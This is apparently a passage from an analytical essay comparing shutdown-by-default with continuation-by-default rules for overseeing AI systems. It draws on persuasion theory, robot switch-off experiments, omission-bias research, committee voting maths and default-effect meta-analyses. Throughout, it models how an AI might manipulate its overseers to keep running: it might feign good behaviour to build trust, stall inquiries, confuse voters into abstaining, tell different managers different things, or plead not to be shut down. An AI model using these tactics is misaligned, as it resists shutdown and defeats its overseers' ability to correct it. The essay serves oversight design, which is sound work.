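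Real audits also raise false alarms. Suppose the audit flags 20% of unsafe AIs and 5% of safe ones each month. A flag in the first month lowers the managers' confidence that the AI is safe from 60% to 27%, and they refuse. A clean result raises it to 64%. After nine clean months, a single flag would no longer make them refuse. This reasoning is correct if an unsafe AI is as likely to slip up in the first month as in the tenth. But an unsafe AI that deliberately behaved well for nine months would gain trust it didn't deserve.

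The prospect of audits can also improve the AI's first briefing. To survive a flag in the first month, the AI would need to raise the managers' confidence to 86% at the outset. Its best chance of doing that is 35%, compared with 50% for raising it to 60%. An AI that looks far enough ahead might accept the lower chance in return for the safety margin.

A new overseer can have a similar effect. Suppose half the firm's reviewers have a threshold of 60% and half have one of 80%, and the AI doesn't know which kind it will face. If it aims for 60%, it succeeds half the time with lenient reviewers and never with strict ones, for an overall chance of 25%. If it aims for 80%, it has a 37.5% chance with either kind, and a win will survive a change of reviewer as long as the new one sees the same evidence. An AI that knew it was facing a lenient reviewer would aim for 60%, and a strict reviewer who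 took over would then refuse it. Rotating reviewers therefore leads the AI to provide more evidence if the firm doesn't announce who is next.

An AI that misjudges its reviewers can fail completely. Robertson modifies the prosecutor example by making the judge loss-averse, and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates that aversion. The cost of acting has a similar effect. If the AI believes that *k* is 0.1 but it is really 0.2, under shutdown by default it will aim for 55% and never get a renewal. The same mistake is much less serious under continuation by default, where the AI would aim for 45% when 40% was enough, lowering its chance of success from 75% to 67%.

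Finally, the AI itself may change. In Renault and colleagues' model, the truth can change from one period to the next, so the belief of an investor who hears nothing drifts back towards the long-run average. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a similar problem. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that an update effectively turns the routing AI into a new system, and that 30% of such systems are safe. Managers who thought in January that the AI was 60% likely to be safe will put this at 57% in February, below their 60% threshold. The AI has to persuade them again each month, and succeeds with a probability of at most 0.57/0.6, or 95%. Its chance of running for the whole year without a break falls from 50% to 28%.

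If half of all such systems are safe, the default determines whether the managers stay persuaded. Without new evidence, their belief that the system is safe drifts towards 50%. Under continuation by default, the threshold is 40%, so once their belief reaches it, the AI never needs to persuade them again. Under shutdown by default, managers at 60% drop to 59% within a month, which is too low for approval, and the AI needs new evidence. Renault and colleagues prove that when there are two possible states, safe and unsafe, the AI's best policy is to maximize its chance of approval each month while revealing as little as possible. With three or more states, it can sometimes do better by staying silent at first.

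### A listener who can walk away

So far the managers have read every briefing to the end, although they gain nothing from this under optimal persuasion. Che and colleagues add the burden of listening. In their model, evidence takes time to produce and absorb, and the receiver can stop at any moment and decide. The sender can't make binding promises about later evidence.

Persuasion can then fail altogether. If the managers expect the AI to tell them only the bare minimum, reading isn't worth their time, so they decide at once. An AI with only a moment to make its case will aim for the bare minimum, as they expected. Che and colleagues prove that this outcome is always possible, however little effort reading takes.

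The managers can also do better if the cost of reading is small enough. Suppose they expect the AI to bring them to 75% before they renew, although 60% would be enough. With a prior of 30%, the AI's best chance of renewal falls from 50% to 40%. Out of 100 AIs, the managers then run 30 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. They gain 20, minus 8 for the cost of acting 40 times, which leaves 12, or 0.12 per briefing. They will read a briefing if reading it costs less than that. The AI gains nothing by stopping at 60%, because managers who expect more evidence will wait for it. Under continuation by default, however, the AI keeps running while they wait.

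Che and colleagues find that, as listening takes less and less effort, the AI may reveal almost any amount between the bare minimum and everything, depending largely on what the managers expect of it. One condition is that listening takes less effort when there is less to learn. If every round of questions takes an hour however little it reveals, the managers will settle for a bit less than 75% to save the last hour. The same argument applies to any lower target, until listening is no longer worthwhile at all. The receiver in their model makes a single, final decision, so the model fits reading one briefing better than a year of monthly votes. In *Slow persuasion*, Escudé and Sinander study a decision maker who acts in every period, and find that a sender provides less information when it can produce evidence only gradually.

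Managers can put pressure on the AI by refusing to consider its briefing only if they would stop the AI without it. At a prior of 50%, managers who disregard the briefing leave the AI running under continuation by default but let it shut down under shutdown by default. Switching to shutdown by default therefore lets them demand more evidence in cases where the AI could previously have ignored their demands.

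In principle, the managers could demand full disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a receiver can force it if they can commit in advance to the sender's worst outcome unless the evidence leaves no doubt. At a prior of 30%, only the 30 safe AIs would then run. But managers would find it hard to refuse on principle to run an AI they were 90% sure was safe. With the numbers above, they lose 1.0 by refusing under continuation by default but only 0.6 under shutdown by default, which makes the threat somewhat easier to keep.

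### When the overseers misjudge where the evidence came from

All these limits assume that the managers know how the AI selected its evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow give some cases where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, for example, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. The limits are the same if the AI can hide results, as long as it can't forge them and the managers know which tests it ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver gives the sender more, so *m*/*t* is an upper limit for an AI facing managers who understand what it is doing.

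A deceptive AI can get past the higher threshold that shutdown by default sets. Suppose the managers believe that an AI with a favourable briefing is 60% likely to be safe, but every AI produces a favourable briefing whether or not it is safe. The managers will renew all 100 AIs, including the 70 unsafe ones. The higher threshold doesn't protect them, because an AI that can fake evidence for a 40% chance of safety can probably fake it for 60% as well.

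The shutdown default does help managers who suspect that a briefing is rigged. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines reports that someone may have secretly influenced. Suppose the managers think an unsafe AI may have rigged its briefing to come out favourable. With a prior of 30% and a threshold of 60%, a favourable briefing can persuade them only if at most 20 of the 70 unsafe AIs would produce one. Once they put the chance of rigging above 29%, no briefing can persuade them to renew. Under continuation by default, their estimate would have to exceed 64% before briefings stopped working. The drawback is that when briefings stop working under the shutdown default, the 30 safe AIs lose their renewals too.

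Reputation might keep an AI honest if people can later learn whether its claims were true. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, a sender faces a series of new receivers who can see its past messages and later evidence about whether they were true. The sender has a reason to tell the truth now so that later receivers will believe it. That reason is weak for an AI whose plan needs only one more renewal, and it disappears if nobody finds out which briefings were false.

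Credit ratings before the financial crisis show what can happen when readers rely on a standard that the sender doesn't follow. Aybas and Turkel cite Griffin and Tang's finding that, among complex debt securities issued before April 2007, only 1.3% of the slices rated AAA met the rating agency's own published default standard for that grade, and 92.5% met only the standard for the grade below. Aybas and Turkel see this as a sender stretching its top category as far as its readers would accept. But investors who trusted the published standard misunderstood what an AAA rating meant, so a model that assumes readers know how the sender chose its evidence doesn't describe them well. The firm's managers could avoid the same mistake by choosing the tests themselves, setting the pass mark before they see any results, and having someone other than the AI run the tests.

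## Whom do hesitation, delay and disagreement help?

The managers in the last section always reached a decision, but when overseers hesitate, delay or split their votes, the default takes effect. To keep running, an AI that runs by default therefore only needs to keep its overseers in doubt, while an AI that stops by default needs them to agree to an extension before its permission expires.

This argument works well for delay and split votes but less well for hesitation, because sympathy may make people hesitate to switch a machine off, and it can also lead them to renew.

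### A robot that asks to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week's activities with it and answered its questions about their tastes. The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the data needed time to save, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With about half of the participants, the robot objected, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared of staying in the dark.

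Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who tried to switch it off waited 10.0 seconds on average after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Most of the extra hesitation came from people whose robot had been businesslike until then. They took 14 seconds, perhaps because the sudden emotion surprised them, while people whose robot had joked and talked about itself took 6.

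The wording is a weakness because people who are told they may switch a robot off don't disobey anyone by leaving it on. Three of the 14 who left it on said they did so because the choice was theirs. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, dealt with this by telling 106 students before the task that they must turn the robot off afterwards. When the students went to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. A third of them (35) left it on. Students who had supervised the robot during the task were about as likely to leave it on as those who had worked with it as equals. The study had no group with a silent robot, so it can't show how much the plea contributed.

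Őrsi and colleagues' count of 35 includes anyone who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. If a robot runs by default, an undecided person leaves it running, just as a convinced one does.

But hesitation doesn't always save the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* describes a 2007 experiment in which a robot begged for its life after people heard that switching it off would permanently erase its memory and personality. They hesitated for 34.5 seconds if the robot had been clever and agreeable during a game, and for 11.8 seconds if it had been neither. According to Őrsi and colleagues, all of them eventually switched it off.

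Nao could instead have been on a timer that shut it down after ten seconds unless the participant pressed a button. Anyone who hesitated too long would then have let it shut down, but someone who pitied it might have pressed the button. Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Some gave more than one reason. Pity and respect are reasons to press the button, while fear of a mistake is a reason not to. If everyone who switched the pleading robot off would also have let the timer run out, the plea would have saved it at most 13 times out of 43, and fewer if some of the 13 left it on only because they froze.

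There seems to be no experiment of this kind. Horstmann and colleagues suggested a robot that shuts down by itself as a subject for future research. Seven years later, Oberlender and Erel (2025) wrote in *It was Tragic* that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied how people respond to a robot that runs out of battery. In their own experiment, 40 students sorted screws while a robotic arm appeared to watch, then pressed a button to switch the arm off. When all its motors cut out at once, most students said it had "died". When it first folded up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep. The students switched the arm off themselves, so the experiment doesn't test a lapse. But if how a shutdown looks changes how people feel about it, a firm could probably make a lapse less distressing, and so weaken a plea against it.

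### Doing harm and letting it happen

The timer would also change what the participant is responsible for. Omission bias is people's tendency to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing the same harm by doing nothing. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes one of the original experiments, by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. John, a tennis player, knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's house dressing, and hopes the opponent will eat it and lose the next day's match. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when the opponent orders it anyway, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet.

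Another early experiment, by Ritov and Baron, measured the size of the bias. Participants imagined a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but would kill some children. They gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Most answers were well below 9 in 10,000. Among those reluctant to vaccinate, the average was about 5, so they would rather leave their child at risk from the flu than give a vaccine about half as likely to kill.

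In all of these cases, doing nothing leaves things as they are, whereas with a lapse, doing nothing ends something. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, tested scenarios in which a change would happen unless someone acted to prevent it, and found that people still preferred not to act. This is the nearest thing to evidence on a reversed default, and it suggests that much of the reluctance to switch off a machine would become reluctance to renew it.

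A bias towards inaction probably doesn't fully explain why people favour the present state of affairs. In their 1994 experiments, Baron and Ritov also found a separate attachment to the present state, and they report that Schweitzer had found one too. A running AI is the present state under either rule. Under continuation by default, both biases favour the AI. Under shutdown by default, they oppose each other, because keeping the AI running requires action. In the last section's example, a cost of acting of 0.2 put the managers' belief thresholds at 40% under continuation by default and 60% under shutdown by default. If they also valued keeping the running system at 0.1, the thresholds would fall to 35% and 55%. The new default would still make renewal harder, but the managers would start from a position that favoured the AI.

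Critics of the research on omission bias, notably Connolly and Reb, argued that vaccination is too complicated a moral problem to test it on, that the questions about death rates confused people, and that the effect might depend on showing the same person both versions of a story. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, followed a plan published in advance to repeat the tennis experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants again judged the harmful action more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held the person more responsible for it.

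*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of about the same size. The plausible range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations, and some signs suggested that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame, which matters here because overseers have to make decisions. Omission bias does seem to influence some real choices. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed the bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to accept a free flu vaccine.

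The findings on blame may matter more to the four managers than those on morality, because the risk of blame is part of what discourages them from acting. If colleagues blame actions more than omissions, managers under shutdown by default have more reason to be careful about renewing.

The evidence on regret is less clear. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, 42 of 62 students thought an investor who missed a bigger gain by staying put would feel better than one who missed it by switching. But participants in Jamison and colleagues' study expected more regret after a harmful omission than after a harmful action. So it is hard to predict whether managers would regret a wrong renewal more than a wrong lapse.

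### Systems that nobody stopped

A machine can also keep running when nobody feels sorry for it. *The Law of Stop* describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes other passengers went past without pressing the marked stop button. An employee eventually pressed it, and the man died ten days later.

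The same work looks for this pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing the harm. (Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.) A cutoff built into the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241 incidents. In the rest, a company, a regulator or a court had to step in. The AI actively resisted in only two cases in the whole set, so nearly all of these systems kept running without having to fight or outwit anyone.

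The 80% is not the share of cases in which hesitant overseers let a bad system run. A stop was available but unused in 340 incidents. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to order or carry it out, and 126 lacked the technology. Even the 340 may include cases in which overseers noticed nothing or thought the system was worth its harms.

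The database also lists things that went wrong, so it will miss many systems that someone quietly stopped in time. The coding is uncertain as well. Two language models classified the incidents and agreed about 80% of the time on what, if anything, had stopped the system. The author then settled the differences.

A renewal date would have helped with some of these incidents but not others. Courts in the United States used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and no one in the process had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. If permission to use it had expired, someone would have had to decide whether to renew it. In 2016, a Tesla went under a lorry because its cameras could not tell the white trailer from the bright sky. A renewal date would not have helped the driver, because the harm happened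 in seconds, too quickly for a scheduled review to prevent it.

### Persuading someone to wait

The Boeing 737 MAX has been under both defaults. After its second fatal crash, in March 2019, the plane could keep flying in each country until the regulator there grounded it. China did so on 11 March, Europe on the 12th and the United States on the 13th. The grounding reversed the default, so each day of uncertainty now kept the planes on the ground instead of in the air. American airlines could not fly the plane until their regulator lifted the order 20 months later, in November 2020, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed.

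An AI could exploit this by making a question slow to answer. Suppose the managers are investigating a complaint about the routing AI and have a 25% chance of finishing each week, so the inquiry takes four weeks on average. The AI buries them in route data and halves that chance, which doubles the average to eight weeks. If the AI runs by default, it gains four weeks on average. Under shutdown by default, suppose the inquiry starts four weeks before the AI's permission expires and the managers won't renew it until they finish. The delay then cuts their chance of finishing in time from 68% to 41%, so the AI would do better to help them finish.

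Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, analyse a subtler way to delay a decision. A regulator can permanently recall a drug that is on the market. News about the drug arrives from outside, and the manufacturer can add to it by running tests whose results it must disclose. The manufacturer wants the recall to come later than the regulator would like, or never.

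If the conflict between the manufacturer and the regulator is large, the manufacturer releases information a little at a time. It says nothing while the regulator is content to wait. When the regulator is about to act, the manufacturer runs a test that will either confirm the problem or reassure the regulator just enough to keep waiting. In the routing example, suppose that a stop is final, that the managers stop the AI when they think it is less than 50% likely to be safe, and that bad news has lowered their estimate to 40%. (This ignores the value of waiting for outside news.) A well-chosen test has a 0.4/0.5, or 80%, chance of raising the estimate to 50%, and otherwise proves the AI unsafe. If bad news lowers the estimate to 40% twice more, the AI's chance of surviving all three tests is 0.8^3, or 51%. As with the optimal briefings in the last section, the managers gain nothing from any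 of these tests.

The manufacturer would do even better if it could promise to reveal everything at a later date, because the regulator would then have a good reason to wait. But the regulator knows that when the date came, a manufacturer that never wanted a recall would rather reveal only a little more. The promise is believable only from a manufacturer that would itself want to withdraw a clearly dangerous drug. Other manufacturers can solve this problem by handing the trials to an outside company, which Orlov and colleagues suggest is one reason why drug firms do so. An AI that offers its overseers an independent audit in three months could be making the same move. Under continuation by default, it keeps running for those three months, but under shutdown by default, the offer helps it only if the overseers renew its permission to run while they wait.

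Shutdown by default thus turns an adviser who wants delay into one who wants a decision soon. Orlov and colleagues show that this kind of adviser can reveal everything at once. Suppose a product manager wants headquarters to launch early and tries to withhold further evidence. If headquarters is close to launching, it knows that the manager will soon be tempted to release more evidence to speed up the launch, so it waits for that evidence. To avoid this wait, the manager releases the evidence sooner, and by the same reasoning sooner still, until all of it comes out immediately. The manager may even do worse than if there had been no evidence to release.

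That seems to be a strong argument for shutdown by default, but only if the decision maker can trust the tests. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2015) studies advisers who know the truth but can offer only their word, and its result is nearly the reverse. A local manager who wants a failing plant to close later than headquarters does can often be fully honest, but late. When the manager says that it is time to close, headquarters realises that it should have closed the plant earlier, but it can't go back, so it follows the advice. A product manager who wants to launch earlier than headquarters does is less convincing, because headquarters can always wait a little longer. The product manager therefore has reason to exaggerate, and only vague information gets through. For a bias of the same size, Grenadier and colleagues find that headquarters is better off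 with the adviser who prefers delay.

Shutdown by default may lead the AI to reveal more evidence, and sooner, if the managers can check that evidence, but it could leave them knowing less if they have only the AI's word. However, the plant manager gives late but honest advice only because the manager's bias is moderate, and he or she does want the plant to close eventually. An AI that always prefers to stay on would never recommend shutdown, so the firm would lose little honest advice by changing the default.

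Both models also concern a single decision that nobody can undo. A final stop under continuation by default fits this well, and a stop that the managers can reverse next week fits less well. A monthly renewal hardly resembles a product launch, because the managers can correct a mistake a month later. They therefore have less reason to hold out for all the evidence, and the AI is under less pressure to provide it, so monthly renewals probably don't force full disclosure. The argument applies better to the first licence, or to a renewal that the firm would find hard to reverse.

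The models also leave out the expiry date. Their decision makers can wait as long as they like, but if the managers wait past the end of the month, the AI stops. This gives the AI a reason to press for a quick vote, especially if an audit that might go against it is due the week after.

### When the committee splits

Suppose that each member of a committee sides with the AI with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that a simple majority decides. Five members cannot tie, so the default doesn't matter and the AI survives 84% of the time. Six members tie 19% of the time, and the default then decides the outcome. The AI therefore survives 74% of the time if the default is shutdown and 93% of the time if it is continuation.

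| Members | Votes needed to act | AI survives, continuation by default | AI survives, shutdown by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 92% | 65% |
| 5 | 3 | 84% | 84% |
| 6 | 4 | 93% | 74% |
| 5 | 4 | 97% | 53% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.8% | 17% |

The gap between the last two columns is the chance that neither side has enough votes to act. It is largest when acting requires all five members. Under continuation by default, the AI then needs only one supporter to keep running, and the chance that all five members oppose it is 0.3^5. Under shutdown by default, it needs the support of all five, which has probability 0.7^5.

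The first row shows the routing firm's own committee of four. If the firm added a fifth manager to avoid ties, the AI's chance would fall from 92% to 84% under continuation by default but rise from 65% to 84% under shutdown by default. So a change that looks like routine good practice would help the overseers under the first rule and the AI under the second.

Ties are also more common for unsafe AIs than for safe ones, if the members are any good at judging. Suppose that each of six members supports a safe AI with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. Changing the default from continuation to shutdown cuts an unsafe AI's chance of survival from 66% to 34%, while a safe one's falls only from 99.9% to 98%. Requiring unanimity from five such members would let only 3% of unsafe AIs continue, but it would also shut down 41% of safe ones.

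A committee with undecided members gives the clearest test of whether doubt is enough. Suppose each of five members supports the AI with probability 40%, opposes it with probability 40% and otherwise abstains, and any action requires three votes. The AI can either confuse half of its opponents, so that they abstain, or win them over.

| What the AI does | AI survives, continuation by default | AI survives, shutdown by default |
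|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 32% |
| Confuses half of its opponents | 94% | 32% |
| Wins over half of its opponents | 94% | 68% |

Confusing opponents works as well as winning them over when an AI keeps running by default, but it achieves nothing when the default is shutdown, as in the first section's example.

Whom hesitation helps depends on how the committee counts abstentions. If renewal requires only more votes for than against, the AI gains whenever it confuses an opponent into abstaining. With this voting rule, confusing half of its opponents raises the AI's chance of renewal under shutdown by default from 41% to 62%. A firm that wants doubt to count against renewal should therefore require a majority of all members, including those who abstain or stay away.

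The calculations also assume that members decide independently, although they will probably read the same briefing. Suppose instead that in half of all months the briefing sways all the members the same way, in the AI's favour 70% of the time, and that in the other half they decide independently. For the committee of six, the gap between the two rules shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9. When all five members of a committee must agree before it can act, the AI's chance of renewal rises from 17% to 43% under shutdown by default and falls from 99.8% to 85% under continuation by default.

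An AI that runs by default gains when the managers overseeing it disagree, so it might tell them different things. If it instead needs renewal to keep running, it gains when they think alike and might brief them all together. That second approach would be harder if each manager checked a different part of the AI's work and recorded a vote before the discussion.

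## How strongly do defaults pull on human decisions?

So far, the cost of acting, *k*, has been an invented number. Experiments on ordinary choices suggest how much defaults matter in practice. On average, switching the default changes what about a quarter of people choose, but the effect varies enormously between studies, and researchers disagree about how much including unpublished failed studies would lower the average. The participants were mostly consumers and employees deciding about their own money, health or shopping. None oversaw an AI, so applying the results to renewals takes some guesswork.

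### Why people stay with a default

*Partitioning default effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) lists three possible causes of default effects: effort, implied endorsement, and attachment to what one already has. When a running AI's permission is about to expire, these causes can favor different outcomes.

Renewing the AI's permission takes time and thought, while letting it run out takes neither, so a lapse is more likely. Even a small effort can put people off. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, describe Choukhmane's economic model of American workplace pensions, in which changing one's contributions acts like a $250 charge. Another month of the routing AI might be worth far more than that to the firm, but the manager who does the paperwork may personally gain little from it.

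Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. *Framing the Default* (Chandrashekar and Fillon, 2024) describes an experiment in which people chose products such as music keyboards. Those who read that the seller was in financial trouble were more likely to switch away from the default, presumably because they no longer trusted the advice. The effect of endorsement on a renewal therefore depends on how the managers understand the rule. If they think the firm's safety staff made expiry the default because such systems are risky, endorsement should make them slower to renew. If they see the expiry date as office routine, they won't read it as advice about the AI. Past renewals may even look like a recommendation to renew again.

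Attachment to what people already have favours renewal, because they tend to compare an alternative with it and give the alternative's losses more weight than its gains. Managers used to the routing AI would notice the bookings they'd have to make by hand if it shut down before they noticed the risks they'd avoid. Dinner and colleagues asked people to imagine a newly extended home with light bulbs already fitted, and to decide whether to keep them or switch to another kind. They found that this sort of attachment can play a major part in default effects, and that a default influences the questions people ask themselves. A manager who first asks "What would we lose without it?" may well reach a different decision from one who first asks "Why should it keep running?"

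### The founding studies

Samuelson and Zeckhauser first demonstrated status-quo bias experimentally in 1988. They asked people to choose between, for example, several investments or several jobs. Some participants saw a neutral list, while others read that one of the options was their current one. People chose an option most often when it was the current one, less often when the list was neutral, and least often when another option was the current one. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the scenarios with 627 Americans and found the bias in all but one, a choice of car colour.

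Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. Harvard employees tended to keep their first health plan even when a more attractive one was available, and teachers rarely changed how they split their pension savings between funds, although changing was easy and almost free. In a later study of car insurance, which Xiao and colleagues also describe, 75% of Pennsylvanians kept a full right to sue rather than give it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers started without the full right, only 20% paid to get it.

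The best-known evidence on defaults comes from pensions and organ donation. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) summarizes both. Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that employees were 50% more likely to join a pension plan if the firm enrolled them automatically and let them leave. Johnson and Goldstein showed in 2003 that over 90% of people were registered organ donors in countries that presume consent, and far fewer in countries where donors must sign up. The organ donation figures measure consent, and the results for actual donations are mixed, as Laurens van Gestel points out in a peer review published with *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect on decision-making* (Chambers, 2023). The gap between consent and donation matters less for a renewal, because a signature is enough to keep the AI running.

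### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared uptake of an option when it was the default and when people had to choose it. Making it the default increased uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68), with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 sets where people made a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by an average of 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Defaults clearly increased uptake in 46 sets, had no clear effect in ten and reduced it in two. Defaults worked best in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones.

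The same analysis roughly tests the three causes. Two people rated how much each study's design was likely to involve effort, endorsement and attachment. For endorsement, defaults that looked like a strong recommendation had an effect about 0.64 larger than those that didn't look like one at all. For attachment, defaults that people would see as the status quo had an effect about 0.31 larger, though this result became uncertain under a stricter statistical test. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments varied it much. It can vary a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, first let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarized statement.

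These ratings suggest that the average of 0.68 is too high for a shutdown-by-default rule. Many of the defaults in that average were options people were attached to, whereas attachment to a familiar AI gives people a reason to override a rule that stops it.

A separate dispute is about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43. Researchers often leave failed experiments unpublished, which makes such averages too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this problem in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04. It was 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study.

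Maier and colleagues gave no separate figure for defaults, but they did give one for nudges that change the structure of a decision, which *How well do nudges work* explains include defaults. The average effect for this group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with the most precise results. Both lower estimates are compatible with anything from no effect to nearly 0.5, and they call the evidence undecided.

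Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also got averages close to zero. They named defaults as an exception but cited only Jachimowicz and colleagues for it, so the exception adds no new evidence. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies and found, if anything, too few large effects. Filling the apparent gaps raised their estimate to 0.80, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, suggest that large effects may be missing because researchers don't bother to test defaults when everyone already knows that they work.

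The corrections are open to question. About 91% of the published nudge effects are positive, and *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) argues that researchers have probably suppressed many unfavourable results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on assuming that true effects spread evenly around their average. If most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, there may be few negative results to suppress. The data can't show which account is right. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues have since conceded that "No Overall Evidence" would have been a better title for their paper, because some nudges may work. They still estimate that only about a fifth of the published effects are larger than 0.3 after correction.

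*A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an effect size of 0.58 for defaults, based on 14 estimates, with an uncertainty range of 0.17 to 1.00. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Nudging Effect of Default Options*, also found that defaults influence decisions. The effect was stronger in Western countries than in Eastern ones, and stronger in financial decisions than in health decisions. But in Chandrashekar and Fillon's experiment with 1,072 Americans, presenting an option as the participant's current one and preselecting it had only a small effect on a choice between jobs and none on a choice between medicines.

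To see what these figures would mean for a renewal, let *p*₁ be the share of overseers who would run the AI under continuation by default and *p*₂ the share who would run it under shutdown by default. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a standard conversion, which gives

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

| Effect size (*d*) | Source | Share running the AI under shutdown by default, if *p*₁ is 90% | The same, if *p*₁ is 50% |
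|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | Jachimowicz and colleagues | 62% | 19% |
| 0.58 | *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | 67% | 23% |
| 0.23 | Maier and colleagues, most precise results | 82% | 39% |
| 0.12 | Maier and colleagues, all results | 86% | 44% |

Even the smallest effect would add up. If it lowered the AI's chance of surviving each review from 90% to 86%, the AI's chance of surviving a year of twelve independent reviews would fall from 28% to 16%. Defaults probably have a larger effect than the typical nudge, but a smaller one than 0.68 in this setting. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Generalizability choice architecture interventions*, conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict where a given nudge will work.

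### Pension effects that shrink with time

Most of these experiments measure a single choice. Choi and colleagues followed employees at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Under the methods of earlier studies, the policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the estimate fell to 0.6% when the researchers included employees' later behaviour.

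Part of the shrinkage is specific to pensions, because people who left their jobs withdrew 42% of their balances in cash and some left too soon to keep their employer's contributions. But part of it happened because employees without automatic enrolment gradually raised their own contributions and caught up. Something similar could happen after a lapse. If the managers forget to renew the routing AI and restart it the following week when the dispatchers complain, the default will have a large effect on whether the AI is running just after the review date, but very little effect on how much it runs over the year.

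### When doing nothing means change

Most studies can't separate the effect of a default from that of the status quo, because doing nothing both accepts the default and leaves things as they are. In Dinner and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the default light bulbs were already in their sockets. Yam and Feldman argue that the experiment measured status-quo bias rather than a default effect, and they planned to test the two separately with about 1,500 participants.

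Once an AI is running, a shutdown-by-default rule sets the default against the status quo. Automatic pension increases do the same. An employee who does nothing pays in more each year and takes home less, and has to opt out to keep things as they are. Earlier research suggested that about 85% of employees accept the increases, but it mostly counted people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues studied such increases at five firms and found that only 40% of the employees still there had their contributions go up on the first due date. In a larger group of 21 plans, the share was 43% on the first due date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

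So in these plans, most people didn't let the default change their contributions. This is probably the closest field evidence on a default that works against the status quo, and it suggests that many overseers would take the trouble to renew. But the employees had a plain reason to opt out, since the increase came out of their pay. They also had to opt out only once to stop later increases, whereas the managers must renew every month. And acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues think the dates may have been more noticeable to the employees in their own sample. If so, a prominent reminder before the expiry date would help the AI by prompting people to act.

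Regret may also push people towards the familiar state. *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, a meta-analysis, found that people who kept the status quo felt 0.45 standard deviations less regret than people who changed it. It found no clear difference in regret between people who acted and people who did nothing. If this holds for overseers, a manager might feel safer renewing a familiar AI than letting it stop, even though renewal requires action. Omission bias, described in the last section, would instead favour letting it stop.

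Experience can also turn people against a default that protects them. *Impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* reports two online studies in which people made the same kind of choice 100 times. They tended to accept the recommended default when it paid more every time, but tended to reject it when it paid less in most rounds, even though it prevented rare losses and paid more on average.

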